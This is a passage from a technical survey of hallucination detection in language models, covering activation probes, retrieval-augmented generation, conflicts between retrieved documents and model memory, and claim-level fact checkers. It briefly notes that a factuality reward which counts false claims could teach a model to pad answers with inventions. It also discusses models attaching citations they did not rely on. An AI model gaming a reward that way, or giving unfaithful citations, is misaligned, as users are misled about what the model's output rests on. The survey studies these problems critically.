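Some of the remainder may come from wording. Sharma and colleagues also trained a classifier on the answer's tokens before the first layer had processed them. At that point the activations encode only which tokens the answer contains, not the question or the word order. The classifier still reached 0.82 on TruthfulQA, against 0.88 for the best layer. The 0.82 compares answers across questions, so it does not show how much wording helps when comparing answers to the same question. Even so, a builder should run the same check before concluding that a probe detects anything deeper than wording.

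The entity probes give a further reason for doubt. Obeso and colleagues ran probes on one model while it read text written by another. The probes detected invented entities in that text almost as well as in their own model's text, with AUROC usually 0.02 to 0.04 lower. They had no access to the writing model's activations, so they could not have relied on a sign of error found only there. They seem to detect whether the reading model registers a detail as wrong.

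### Using a probe on other questions and other models

A probe has to work on questions its builder did not foresee, and studies disagree about whether probes do. Ye and colleagues say that FLaG loses little when they train it on one set of questions and test it on another. Dubanowska and colleagues (2025) reach the opposite conclusion in *Representation-based broad hallucination detectors fail to generalize out of distribution*. Obeso and colleagues found that probes transfer better from long answers to short ones than the reverse. Probes trained on long answers came within 0.05 of the AUROC of specialised probes on short ones, but those trained on short answers fell about 0.10 behind on long ones. Short answers are much cheaper to label, so a developer may be tempted to use only those.

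Moving the classifier itself to another model is harder, because each model arranges its activations differently. When Sharma and colleagues applied a LOTUS classifier from one model to the other without adjustment, its AUROC on one set of questions fell to 0.49 in one direction and 0.44 in the other, no better than guessing. They then used unlabeled paired answers to learn a mapping between the two models' activations, which brought the AUROC to within 0.02 to 0.06 of that of a classifier trained on the new model. Ye and colleagues report figures above 0.72 for every transfer of FLaG between models.

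All of these methods need activations, which in practice requires running a model whose weights are available. Companies that sell access to a model usually return only text and perhaps a few token probabilities. A developer using such a model could pass its answer through an open model and probe the open model's activations, though this requires an extra pass through the second model. In experiments by Obeso and colleagues, every probe did worse on text from larger models than on text from smaller ones, probably because the probed model had not learned some of the facts being checked. They tested this only with open models of up to 70 billion parameters, so a developer would have to measure how well it works on answers from a stronger commercial model.

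## Grounding answers in retrieved sources

A probe can flag an invented birthday but can't supply the right one. If somebody has published the date, a system can look it up and give the model the text before it answers. Researchers call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and chatbots that search the web before answering use a form of it.

### From a question to a sourced answer

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, introduced the name for a system that looked things up in Wikipedia. Most later systems follow roughly the same steps:

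1. Split the documents into short passages. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words.
2. Index them. A small neural network, the encoder, turns each passage into an embedding, and the system stores the embeddings in a form that it can search quickly.
3. Search. A second encoder turns the question into an embedding, and the system looks for passages whose embeddings have a high inner product with it (the sum of the products of matching numbers). Other systems match words instead.
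4. Rank the results and keep the best few, such as five or ten. Some systems use a slower, more accurate model to reorder them first.
5. Insert the passages into the model's input, next to the question.
6. Generate the answer, one token at a time as usual.

The search gives each passage $z$ a probability $p(z\mid x)$ of being the right one for question $x$. The probability of an answer $y$ is then

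$$p(y\mid x)\approx\sum_{z}p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,z),$$

where the sum runs over the passages that the system kept. Suppose a person was born on 3 July and the search returns two passages. One is the person's obituary, with a weight of 0.7, and after reading it the model gives 3 July a probability of 0.9. The other is about a namesake. It has a weight of 0.3, and it leads the model to give 3 July only 0.05. The total is $0.7\times0.9+0.3\times0.05=0.645$.

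That is far better than the 1/365 the model would give without documents. But even with retrieval, the system still samples its answer from a distribution, so at a temperature of 1 it would give some other answer about a third of the time.

Many systems now put all the passages into a single prompt instead of averaging over them. The sum then has only one term, where $z$ is the full set of passages, and the model has to tell the obituary from the passage about the namesake.

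A model given retrieved passages still draws on its memory, which can fill gaps in the passages but can also supply something false. Lewis and colleagues describe a system writing a quiz question about Hemingway. The system gave a high weight to the passage that mentioned *The Sun Also Rises* when it began the title, but the weights evened out after the first word because the model could finish the title from memory. On one set of questions, the system answered correctly 11.8% of the time even when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer.

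Giving a model a correct document can greatly improve its accuracy. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) asked GPT-4o and five other models 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news and similar subjects. GPT-4o answered 47% correctly from memory and 94% with a correct document. On questions about news stories from March 2024, its accuracy rose from 9% to 97%.

### Failed searches and misread pages

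In practice the search sometimes fails. As an illustration, suppose it finds the right page for 80% of questions. The model answers 5% of those questions wrongly, and 40% of the ones for which the search failed. The total error rate is

$$0.8\times0.05+0.2\times0.40=0.04+0.08=0.12,$$

and two thirds of the errors come from the failed searches. Even a model that never misread a page would still be wrong 8% of the time. Raising the success rate of the search to 95% would do more, bringing the total down to 6.75%. So would a model that abstained on three quarters of the questions it now gets wrong after a failed search, since the total would fall to 6%.

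To do this calculation for a real system, a developer has to know when a search has failed. That can be hard to tell, because a page can be on the right subject and still not answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines retrieved text as sufficient if some plausible answer to the question follows from it. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the text sufficient.

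The definition of sufficient context doesn't require the answer to be true, so a page that gives a wrong date still counts as sufficient for a question about that date. This makes the label usable in a running system, where nobody has the correct answers to compare with. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one example, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases.

Joren and colleagues also had five models answer questions that people had labelled by whether the text was sufficient to answer them. The percentages match a split of the 115 cases into 63 with sufficient text and 52 without, and the last column is calculated from that split.

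| Model | Wrong, sufficient text | Wrong, insufficient text | Abstained, insufficient text | Wrong answers that came from insufficient text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 36.5% | 53.8% | 19 of 21 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 40.4% | 50.0% | 21 of 30 |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 15.4% | 61.5% | 8 of 16 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5% | 19.2% | 73.1% | 10 of 21 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4% | 34.6% | 55.8% | 18 of 34 |

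These numbers are small and come from 2024 models, but they show that the best fix depends on the model. Nearly all of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's errors followed a failed search. GPT-4o made as many errors with sufficient text as without it, so better search alone would not have prevented many of them.

### Answering when the documents don't

Joren and colleagues report that models abstain less when given documents. On FreshQA, a set of questions about facts that change over time, Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question when it had no documents and on only 18.6% when it had them. Most of that drop is appropriate, since the documents were sufficient to answer 77% of the questions. But they were insufficient for about 23%, so even if every abstention fell on one of those, the model answered about 4% of all the questions without enough information.

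When the documents were insufficient, Gemini still answered 41% of the FreshQA questions correctly, compared with none without documents. A document can provide one missing fact while the model supplies the rest, and a guess on a yes/no question has an even chance of being right.

The wording of the prompt may also have discouraged abstention. When documents were supplied, the main prompt was an instruction to give an accurate and concise answer ending in a fixed phrase, with no option to say "I don't know". A developer can easily test for this by adding a line that explicitly invites the model to abstain.

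Models sometimes answer correctly even when the retrieved text is insufficient, so refusing in every such case would lose correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead trained a simple classifier to predict errors from the sufficiency label and the model's own confidence. The system answers only when the predicted risk of error is below a cut-off. Among the questions it answered, the share it got right was up to 10 percentage points higher than with confidence alone. The gain was smaller on other combinations of model and questions, and on one combination the fitted classifier made no use of the sufficiency label. Fine-tuning Mistral on examples that ended in "I don't know" worked much worse. On one set of multi-step questions, the model abstained less often after the training, on about 2% of questions instead of 12%.

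### When the document and the model's memory disagree

A document can also be wrong, and the model's answer may then follow either the document or what the model learned in training. Wu and colleagues created such conflicts by altering the answers in documents. One question asked for the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation, which is 30 mg. Without a document, GPT-4o answered 20 mg. It answered 30 mg with the correct document and 45 mg with a document altered to give that dose. When the document gave 300 mg, GPT-4o went back to answering 20 mg.

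When GPT-4o's answer from memory was right and the document was wrong, it followed the document 60.8% of the time. When its answer from memory was wrong and the document was right, it kept that answer only 4.1% of the time. Claude Opus followed wrong documents less often, 31.3% of the time, and accepted correct ones as often as GPT-4o did.

All the models were less likely to adopt a value the further it was from their own answer, which explains the 300 mg case. This tendency protects users against absurd errors but not against a misprint or an outdated figure. The models were also less likely to follow the document when they had assigned a high probability to the answer they remembered.

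A model that repeats an error from a retrieved document may be following its instructions. The standard prompt was to answer using the retrieved text, so a model that answered "45 mg" was faithful to the document even though the answer was factually wrong. GPT-4 followed the documents less often when the prompt also included an instruction to use reasonable judgment. Whether that is an improvement depends on the product, since a company that wants answers from its own manual will not want the model to override it.

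Wu and colleagues also tried to resolve the conflicts automatically. They had the model answer with and without the document, then kept the answer with the higher average token probability. These probabilities were distributed differently with and without a document, so a better version of the method compared percentiles instead. It raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%.

However, that accuracy gives equal weight to conflicts in which the document is wrong and conflicts in which the memory is wrong. The correction cut the rate at which GPT-4o adopted a wrong document from about 61% to 21%, but raised the rate at which it kept a wrong memory from about 4% to 17%. If fewer than about a quarter of the conflicts come from wrong documents, the correction causes more errors than it prevents. Wu and colleagues planted far more errors than a normal collection would contain, and they warn that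 their rates do not describe ordinary use. For a well-kept collection, it is probably better not to apply the correction.

### When the answer departs from an accurate document

Models can also go wrong when the document is right and contains everything they need. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, looked for the cause inside Llama models. Each layer of these models has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which seems to store much of what the model learned in training. The team devised a score for each:

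- The context score takes the tenth of the document's tokens to which an attention head pays most attention, and measures how similar their activations are to that of the token the model is writing.
- The memory score measures how much a feed-forward network changes the probabilities for the next token.

They applied the scores to Llama 2 7B's answers in RAGTruth, a collection of answers based on supplied documents, in which annotators had marked unsupported statements. In 1,006 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, the average context score was lower for hallucinated answers than for faithful ones. The memory score was higher for hallucinated answers, mainly in the later layers. In most cases the attention heads attended to the relevant text, but the information was lost before it reached the output.

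This fits the explanation that memory overrides the document, although other explanations are possible. A token copied from the document will resemble it, so a low context score may mean only that the model was adding something that wasn't in the document. Annotators would mark such an addition as unsupported even if it were true. Sun and colleagues also disturbed the attention heads and amplified the feed-forward networks. Interfering with the heads and networks linked to hallucination changed the model's loss on faithful answers much more than interfering with others did. This shows that they matter for writing faithful answers, but not that they cause unfaithful ones.

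In a more direct test, the researchers reversed the change as the model wrote. When the scores indicated a likely hallucination, they strengthened the selected attention heads and weakened the selected feed-forward networks. When comparing answers for truthfulness, GPT-4o preferred the resulting answers more often than the originals, though the effect was limited.

The detector itself adds up the memory scores $P$ and subtracts the context scores $E$, using only the layers and heads that had been most informative:

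$$H=\alpha\sum_{l}P^{l}-\beta\sum_{l,h}E^{l,h},$$

where $l$ is the layer, $h$ the head, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted weights. On RAGTruth, it reached an AUROC of 0.75 for Llama 2 7B, ahead of 0.73 for RAGAS, a method that compares the answer with the documents, and 0.51 for perplexity. For Llama 3 8B, its AUROC was also 0.75, and the classifier by Azaria and Mitchell came second with 0.71. The comparison for Llama 2 13B is less trustworthy, because four rival methods have exactly the same scores there as on the 7B model, which looks like a copying error.

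Large differences between the tasks may explain why these results seem to conflict with those of Wu and colleagues, whose models rarely repeated a wrong answer from memory when given a correct document. Wu and colleagues asked for one number, date or name that the document stated outright. RAGTruth includes news summaries and descriptions written from data, which give the model many more chances to add details.

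### Search and citations in newer models

The experiments so far used models from 2024 or earlier. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested more recent ones on questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. The full set has 950 opening questions, but to limit costs the team used 100 of the 250 in each of the first three subjects and all 200 on programming. A second language model played the user and asked two follow-up questions, so each conversation had three turns.

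Outside programming, the prompt told the model to cite a source for every factual claim. An automatic judge picked out up to five claims per answer, looked for each source on the web, read its full text and asked two questions. Does the source exist as cited? Does it support the claim? A claim counted as hallucinated if either answer was no. For programming, an answer counted as hallucinated if it contained any invented package, import or function call. These are the hallucination rates:

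| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research papers | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

A true claim with a wrong citation counts as a hallucination here, so the 60% is not the share of Claude's claims that were false. Without search, the model had to recall both the source and its contents, and the questions deliberately covered obscure material. The test is therefore a better measure of whether a reader can trust the citations than of how often a chatbot misinforms people.

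Search halved Claude's rate on average, but it didn't help Claude on programming or GPT-5.2 on law. For research papers, search reduced Claude's bad references by a larger proportion than its unsupported claims. The share of claims whose source did not exist as cited fell from 38.6% to 7.0%, while the share that the source did not support fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. Since at most 7.0 of the remaining 29.5 points can involve a bad reference, at least three quarters of the claims still unsupported with search cited a real source that didn't back them up. The same calculation gives at least 87% for GPT-5.2.

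Such errors are harder to spot than an invented paper, because the link works and the title fits. Fan and colleagues give the example of a claim that SimpleQA, a set of test questions, covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The cited paper exists, but it says that SimpleQA questions must have answers that do not change over time.

One cause is that the models could not open PDF files from the search results, the format of many research papers. They may have found the right paper and filled in its contents from a summary or from memory, whereas the judge could read the PDF. Claude also cited encyclopedias more often than GPT-5.2, which cited more research papers, so part of Claude's lead may come from choosing sources that were easier to read.

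The judge also made mistakes. In a check of about 120 claims on research papers, it agreed with two human annotators on 97% of references but only 88% of content. The annotators agreed with each other on 92.5% of content. Gaps of a few points between models are therefore weak evidence of a real difference, but the drop from 84% to 30% is far too large for judging errors to explain. The results date from February 2026 and don't cover later models such as GPT-5.6 Sol.

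In a conversation, the model's earlier citations become part of its input, so it can repeat false ones. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in the first turn reappeared later, and hallucination rates rose over the three turns in subjects that required citations. Rates fell in programming, probably because the follow-up questions were narrower. A system that checks only new sources would miss a false reference repeated from an earlier answer.

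It also matters when a system searches. In a separate test with short questions, Fan and colleagues found that models abstained more often when asked about made-up papers and artworks than about real but obscure ones. This fits Lindsey and colleagues' suggestion that a faintly familiar name switches off the model's refusal. A system that searches only when the model expresses doubt may therefore skip the search for obscure real things, where it would help most.

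### Legal research tools

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024) tested legal research tools in a preregistered experiment and found that those from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, although some providers of such tools had promised "hallucination-free" legal citations. The tools hallucinated less than GPT-4, a general chatbot. But if errors are independent, a lawyer who asks ten questions of a tool with a 17% error rate has an 84% chance of getting at least one hallucination.

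The products are closed, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a bad answer began with a failed search or a misread case. These problems need different fixes. A lawyer can search again after a failed search, but has to read the case to catch a misreading.

Fan and colleagues took most of their legal questions from this line of work, so their results partly update it. With search, Claude Opus 4.5 had a rate of 33.0% and GPT-5.2 Thinking had 35.6%. These figures can't show whether the field has improved since 2024, because they come from general models with web search, not from specialised legal products, and because Fan and colleagues scored single claims with a strict citation test.

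### What a document does to uncertainty scores

The uncertainty scores described earlier, such as semantic entropy, can miss some of the remaining errors because a retrieved document can lead the model to give the same wrong answer repeatedly. For example, the model may copy a misprinted birthday into all ten samples.

Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, measured the effect on two old, small models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. They sampled ten answers to each question with no document, with a relevant one and with an irrelevant one. On questions about lesser-known subjects, Mistral's average semantic entropy was 5.66 without a document, 3.26 with a relevant one and 3.73 with an irrelevant one. The drop with an irrelevant document was 80% as large as the drop with a relevant one for Mistral, and 29% as large for Llama 2. Their formula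 gives every group of answers equal weight, so their entropy values are not on the same scale as Farquhar's.

Some of this may have a harmless explanation. If the model replies in all ten samples that the document doesn't mention the answer, the entropy is low because the samples agree, but nobody is misled. The averages do not separate such replies from confident errors.

To find where the scores go wrong, Soudani and colleagues set out five rules for how uncertainty should change when a model is given a document. The table shows how Llama 2's average semantic entropy changed on the same questions. The first four rows use documents from a keyword search, and the last uses deliberately irrelevant documents.

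| Answer before and after the document | Uncertainty should | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same, and right | fall | 3.78 | 3.21 |
| The same, and wrong | rise | 4.16 | 3.55 |
| Wrong, then right | fall | 4.89 | 3.02 |
| Right, then wrong | rise | 4.15 | 3.55 |
| The same, with an irrelevant document | stay about the same | 3.90 | 4.32 |

Uncertainty fell in the first four rows, including the two where it should have risen. The rules assume that the document is accurate and therefore contradicts a wrong answer. But a keyword search can return a page that doesn't address the point or repeats the error, so the pages may explain part of the failure. However, when Soudani and colleagues supplied documents known to be relevant, uncertainty still fell significantly for answers that changed from right to wrong, from 4.83 to 3.69.

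The last row qualifies the finding about irrelevant documents. When Llama 2 kept its answer, an irrelevant document made it slightly less certain. But its average uncertainty over all the questions fell, so the fall must have come from questions where the document changed the answer. Those are the cases to worry about, because an irrelevant document is a poor reason to change an answer and become more certain.

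Soudani and colleagues then corrected the scores by multiplying each one by

$$1.20-\bigl(0.05\,s+0.05\,e_1+0.90\,e_2\bigr).$$

Here $s$ measures whether the answer stayed the same, $e_1$ how well the document supports the old answer, and $e_2$ how well it supports the new one, all between 0 and 1. In the most successful version, $e_1$ and $e_2$ came from MiniCheck, a small model trained to check statements against a text. If an answer changed after retrieval and the document gives no support to the old answer, its score is multiplied by 0.30 when the document fully supports the new answer and by 1.20 when it doesn't support it at all.

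The correction raised the AUROC of semantic entropy for Llama 2 from 0.64 to 0.72 on the questions about lesser-known subjects, and from 0.73 to 0.80 on trivia. Nearly all of the weight is on $e_2$, so the improvement comes mainly from checking the answer against the document. This check relies on the document being correct. If the document gives the wrong dose of olanzapine, for example, the correction makes an answer that copies that dose look more certain.

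## Checking each claim against evidence

A developer can also compare an answer with a document, without using an uncertainty score. This works on any finished answer, including one from a commercial model that returns only text. The developer usually splits the answer into claims, rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, finds evidence, and judges the claim against it. Belikova and Rykov distinguish between claims that the evidence supports, claims that it contradicts and claims that it leaves undetermined.

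### A two-sentence biography

Suppose an assistant writes this about a fictitious chemist and cites her obituary:

> Mara Ellwood was born in Leeds on 3 July 1951. She taught chemistry at a university there for thirty years and played the cello in an amateur orchestra.

According to the obituary, she was born in Leeds on 13 July 1951, began teaching chemistry at a Leeds university in 1980 and retired in 2010. It doesn't mention music. Suppose also that she really played the cello, and that the orchestra's website lists her.

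Splitting gives four claims. The rewriting step replaces "she" with her name and "there" with Leeds, because a search for "She taught chemistry there" would find nothing useful.

| Claim | In the obituary | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Mara Ellwood was born in Leeds. | Born in Leeds | Supported |
| Mara Ellwood was born on 3 July 1951. | Born on 13 July 1951 | Contradicted |
| Mara Ellwood taught chemistry at a university in Leeds for thirty years. | Began in 1980, retired in 2010 | Supported |
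| Mara Ellwood played the cello in an amateur orchestra. | Nothing | Not found |

The obituary supports two of the four claims, although three are true. If the checker also searched the web, it might find the orchestra's website and mark the cello claim as supported. The claim would then pass as factual, but its citation would still be wrong.

If we judged whole sentences, we would reject both, even though each contains something true. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found in *FActScore* that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

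### FActScore and SAFE

Min and colleagues turned this procedure into a score, the share of an answer's claims that a chosen source supports. For an answer $y$ with claims $A_y$ and a source $C$, it is

$$f(y)=\frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a\in A_y}\mathbb{1}[a\text{ is supported by }C].$$

*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source successor, lists three assumptions behind the formula: whether the source supports a claim is beyond dispute, every claim matters equally, and the source does not contradict itself. In the example, the wrong birthday counts the same as the missing cello, because the score weights all claims equally and records only "supported" or "not supported".

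Three systems wrote biographies of 183 people, and annotators checked the claims against Wikipedia. They found support for 42.5% of InstructGPT's claims, 58.3% of ChatGPT's and 71.5% of those from PerplexityAI, which searches the web. For ChatGPT, the share fell from 80% for the people mentioned most often in training text to 16% for those mentioned least. The biographies averaged 26 to 41 claims, depending on the system, and each cost about $4 to check by hand.

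Min and colleagues then automated the work, using one model to split the text and another to judge each claim against retrieved Wikipedia passages. They report an error of less than 2%, but this compares two averages, so wrong approvals and wrong rejections cancel out. Tossing a coin for each claim would give a score of about 50%, only 8.3 points from ChatGPT's true score. No single version of the checker stayed within 2 points for all three systems. The one that missed ChatGPT's score by 0.4 points missed PerplexityAI's by 9.9. The automatic score is useful for ranking models but is weaker evidence about any single claim, as Min and colleagues acknowledge.

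In 2024, Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which uses Google instead of Wikipedia. For each claim, a language model writes five search queries, reading the results of each before writing the next, and then reaches a verdict. *HalluLens* (2025) identifies the model SAFE originally used as GPT-3.5-turbo.

SAFE can check subjects that Wikipedia doesn't cover, but Fan and colleagues point out that it reads only the snippets on the search results page. It can miss evidence in a table or deep in an article, and an ambiguous snippet can seem to confirm a false claim. The judge that Fan and colleagues built for HalluHard reads whole pages instead, and stops searching once it has enough evidence. It agreed with human annotators on whether a source supports a claim 88% of the time, compared with 84.9% for an OpenAI model with web search and 81.8% for SAFE.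 The test had about 120 claims, so the gap between the best and worst results is only about seven claims.

The new judge cost about a third as much as the OpenAI model. Its searches cost roughly one cent per answer, and the rest paid for GPT-5-mini, which did the judging. The annotators needed around ten hours for the ten answers in the test.

### Faster checks and longer answers

VeriScore, also from 2024, checks only claims that a source could settle, leaving out opinions and advice. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that VeriScore takes about 100 seconds to check a typical answer, using 14 model calls to extract the claims, 23 searches, and 23 more model calls to judge the claims.

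Rajendhran and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to extract and judge all the claims in one call, using evidence from a search for each sentence. The model was 6.6 times faster than VeriScore, and its scores for whole answers had a correlation of 0.80 with VeriScore's. Verdicts on individual claims agreed less closely. The model gave the same verdict on 66% of VeriScore's claims, gave a different one on 17.6%, and missed 15% entirely. These figures measure agreement between two automatic checkers, so they don't measure how often either one is right.

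*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) instead keeps VeriScore's separate steps but runs many of them at once, which cuts the time per answer from two minutes to less than five seconds. The developer still pays for most of the model calls.

A score based only on the share of supported claims rewards a model for writing very little. SAFE and VeriScore therefore also reward the number of claims. In the version that Rajendhran and colleagues give, an answer with $S$ supported claims out of $n$ has

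$$P=\frac{S}{n},\qquad R=\min\left(1,\frac{n}{K}\right),\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where $K$ is the median number of claims in the models' answers. With $K=20$, ten supported claims and no others score 0.67. Adding five false claims raises the score to 0.71, because $R$ counts false claims too. If $R$ counted only supported claims, the score would fall to 0.57. A developer who uses such a score as a training reward should count only the supported ones, or the model could learn to pad its answers with inventions.

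### Three kinds of judge

Whether the evidence comes from a search or from the user, the judge has to decide if the text supports the claim. An entailment classifier, the kind of natural language inference model that semantic entropy uses to compare answers, can do this with little compute. But its training data usually pairs short texts, while the evidence for a claim may be spread over a document. To confirm that Ellwood taught for thirty years, for example, a judge has to combine the year she began with the year she retired.

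*MiniCheck* (2024) trains small models to check claims whose support is spread across several sentences. For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support the fact only when combined, then wrote a document containing all of these pairs. Leaving out one sentence usually gave a similar document that no longer supported the claim. Training on both versions teaches the model to detect when part of the support is missing.

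*MiniCheck* also compares judges on LLM-AggreFact, a test made from ten sets of human-labelled claims. It scores them by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims a judge accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects, so guessing gets 50%.

| Judge | Kind | Balanced accuracy | Cost of about 13,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 trained on entailment data | Entailment classifier | 61.4% | $0.24 |
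| AlignScore | Small trained checker | 70.4% | $0.20 |
| MiniCheck (Flan-T5 version) | Small trained checker | 74.7% | $0.24 |
| GPT-3.5 | Large model | 69.6% | $4.75 |
| GPT-4 | Large model | 75.3% | $107 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Large model | 74.1% | $165 |

MiniCheck and the entailment classifier in the first row start from the same Flan-T5 model, so their 13-point difference comes from the training examples. At these 2024 prices, judging an answer with 23 claims would cost about 19 cents with GPT-4 and 0.04 cents with MiniCheck, not counting the cost of splitting the answer into claims and searching for evidence. The best judge had an average error rate of about 25%, and none of the judges tested scored above 60% on ExpertQA, a set with questions written by experts.

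Splitting the sentences further did little to improve accuracy. It raised GPT-4's score by 0.3 points while doubling the cost, and it lowered the best MiniCheck model's score by 1.4 points. Splitting may still be worthwhile for finding evidence, and it shows the reader which part of a sentence is wrong.

A small classifier can also fail badly on unfamiliar material. In *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Chundru and Biswas (2026) trained an entailment model on HaluEval, a set of hallucinations that ChatGPT wrote on request. The model had an AUROC of 0.977 on new examples from HaluEval, but only 0.515 on 106 biomedical claims from another set, SciFact. Its accuracy on those claims was 34.9%, and its published scores exactly match those of a classifier that calls every claim false. A model pretrained on biomedical text and then trained on only 484 SciFact examples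 reached an AUROC of 0.808.

The classifier's success on HaluEval's question-answering examples may not have depended on the evidence. When Chundru and Biswas removed the supplied passages, its F1 score on those questions fell only from 0.97 to 0.96. They suggest that many of the false answers looked implausible on their own. On summaries, removing the source lowered the score from 0.96 to 0.73, so the classifier did use the source there. A developer can run the same test on any judge, and should distrust one that performs equally well without the evidence.

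Large language models seem to handle varied text better than entailment classifiers do. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, labelled 80 extracted claims by whether they followed from the original sentence and its context. GPT-4o's judgments differed from these labels on five claims, and an entailment classifier's differed on 12 or 32, depending on its setup. The sample is small, and checking whether a claim follows from an answer is easier than checking it against a long document.

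On RAGTruth, the annotated answers that Sun and colleagues used, RAGAS had an AUROC of 0.73, which means that it ranked a faithful answer as more suspect than a hallucinated one about 27% of the time. Belikova and Rykov explain that such scores can't be compared with those of FActScore or VeriScore, because in RAGTruth annotators mark stretches of text, while the other two score rewritten claims. If an annotator marks "on 3 July 1951" and a detector flags only the "3", the detector's score depends on how the test treats partial overlap. In one of their examples, the same prediction scores anywhere from 0.27 to 1.00.

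### Three tests of a citation

A citation can fail because the source doesn't exist, because the source doesn't support the claim, or because the model didn't rely on it. Searching for the title and author will usually settle whether the source exists. Checking whether it supports the claim requires reading it. When models could search, most of their remaining errors in HalluHard were claims that the cited source didn't support. The presence of a citation is very weak evidence that a sentence is supported. In PerplexityAI's biographies, Min and colleagues found citations on 36.0% of supported sentences and 37.6% of unsupported ones.

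Reliance is the hardest to check, because a correct citation looks the same whether or not the model used the source. In some systems, the model writes an answer from memory, and a search then looks for pages to cite that agree with it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation faithful only if the source supports the statement and also had a causal effect on it.

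Researchers tested Cohere's Command R+, a model trained to answer from documents with citations. The model first answered questions using five Wikipedia passages. The researchers then took a few words it had supported with a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", appended them to a different document, and asked again. When the altered document was a random one, Command R+ cited it for those words in 12% of cases. It did so in 57% of cases when it had previously marked the document as relevant but not cited it, and in 55% when it had cited the document for something else.

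Wallat and colleagues conclude that models often answer from memory and then look for a document that matches. The experiment is good evidence that Command R+ attaches citations by matching words. It doesn't establish where the answers came from, since the model could have taken an answer from a genuine passage and then added the extra citation. Cohere's procedure also has the model write an answer without citations before writing the cited version, which may encourage such matching. The 57% is the share of altered documents that the model cited, not the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful.

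A reader who only wants to know whether a claim is true needs just a supporting source, whether the system found it before or after writing the answer. A hospital that updates a guideline and expects the assistant's answers to change with it also needs those answers to rely on the document. The hospital can test this by changing a value in the document, as Wu and colleagues did with drug doses, and checking whether the answer changes to match.

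### Where claim checking goes wrong

Splitting a sentence into separate claims can change its meaning. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a podcast on electric vehicles in which John Smith supports government regulations. The extracted claim "John Smith supports government regulations" sounds complete, but a search may find that he opposes regulation of AI or healthcare, and the checker will then reject an accurate sentence. They propose checking each claim twice, once as extracted and once with all its context restored. Missing context is a problem if it changes the verdict, but the reasons for the verdict matter too, because a claim can pass on evidence about a different person with the same surname.

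Claimify, a method for extracting claims, skips any sentence that remains ambiguous even in context. This avoids checking a claim the writer never made, but it also leaves any clear claims in the same sentence unchecked.

The score also depends on how finely the checker splits the claims, and there is no natural place to stop. If it divides Ellwood's date of birth into "born in July 1951" and "born on the 3rd of the month", the obituary supports three claims out of five, and the score rises from 50% to 60% without any change to the biography.

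A claim without evidence is easy to mistake for a false one. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's claims that annotators had labelled unsupported. Thirteen contradicted a sentence in Wikipedia, but seven were labelled unsupported mainly because Wikipedia didn't mention what they described, such as an actor's donations to charity. Another three were annotation errors. In one, the annotator missed that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul*, because the information was on the newspaper's page, not his.

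Unsupported verdicts seem to depend more than supported ones on which source the checker searches. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced Google with Wikipedia in a SAFE-style checker. Its count of supported claims had a correlation of 0.93 with SAFE's, but its count of unsupported claims had a correlation of only 0.82. A product should therefore show "not found" separately from "contradicted", so that users can look further for evidence of a claim that wasn't found and correct one that was contradicted.

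A checker can also approve a false claim because its source is wrong. Wikipedia's text said the film *Kick* brought its director several awards, but a table of awards correctly listed only one. A checker that retrieved only the text would approve the false claim. If the model that wrote the claim had used the same text, the claim would match the evidence perfectly. A second source helps only if it didn't copy the first.

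The judge model may also accept the same falsehoods that the writing model produces. Without any evidence, ChatGPT approved 90.1% of the claims in its own biographies, but annotators found only 58.3% supported. It overrated InstructGPT's biographies by even more, approving 82.1% of claims when the true figure was 42.5%, so a bias towards its own output doesn't fully explain the errors. When Min and colleagues gave it Wikipedia passages, the share it approved in its own biographies fell to 65.1%, though it still mostly erred by approving unsupported claims. Using a different company's model as the judge may not remove this bias, since Zhou and colleagues found that different models often choose the same made-up answers.

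## Testing whether a detector works

A published AUROC describes one detector on one set of answers. Belikova and Rykov treat the score as a property of the pair, because the test set determines which errors occur and what counts as catching one. Anyone choosing a detector therefore has to test it on answers like those it will check:

1. Define the error. Decide whether a true statement that the source doesn't support counts, and whether "I don't know" does.
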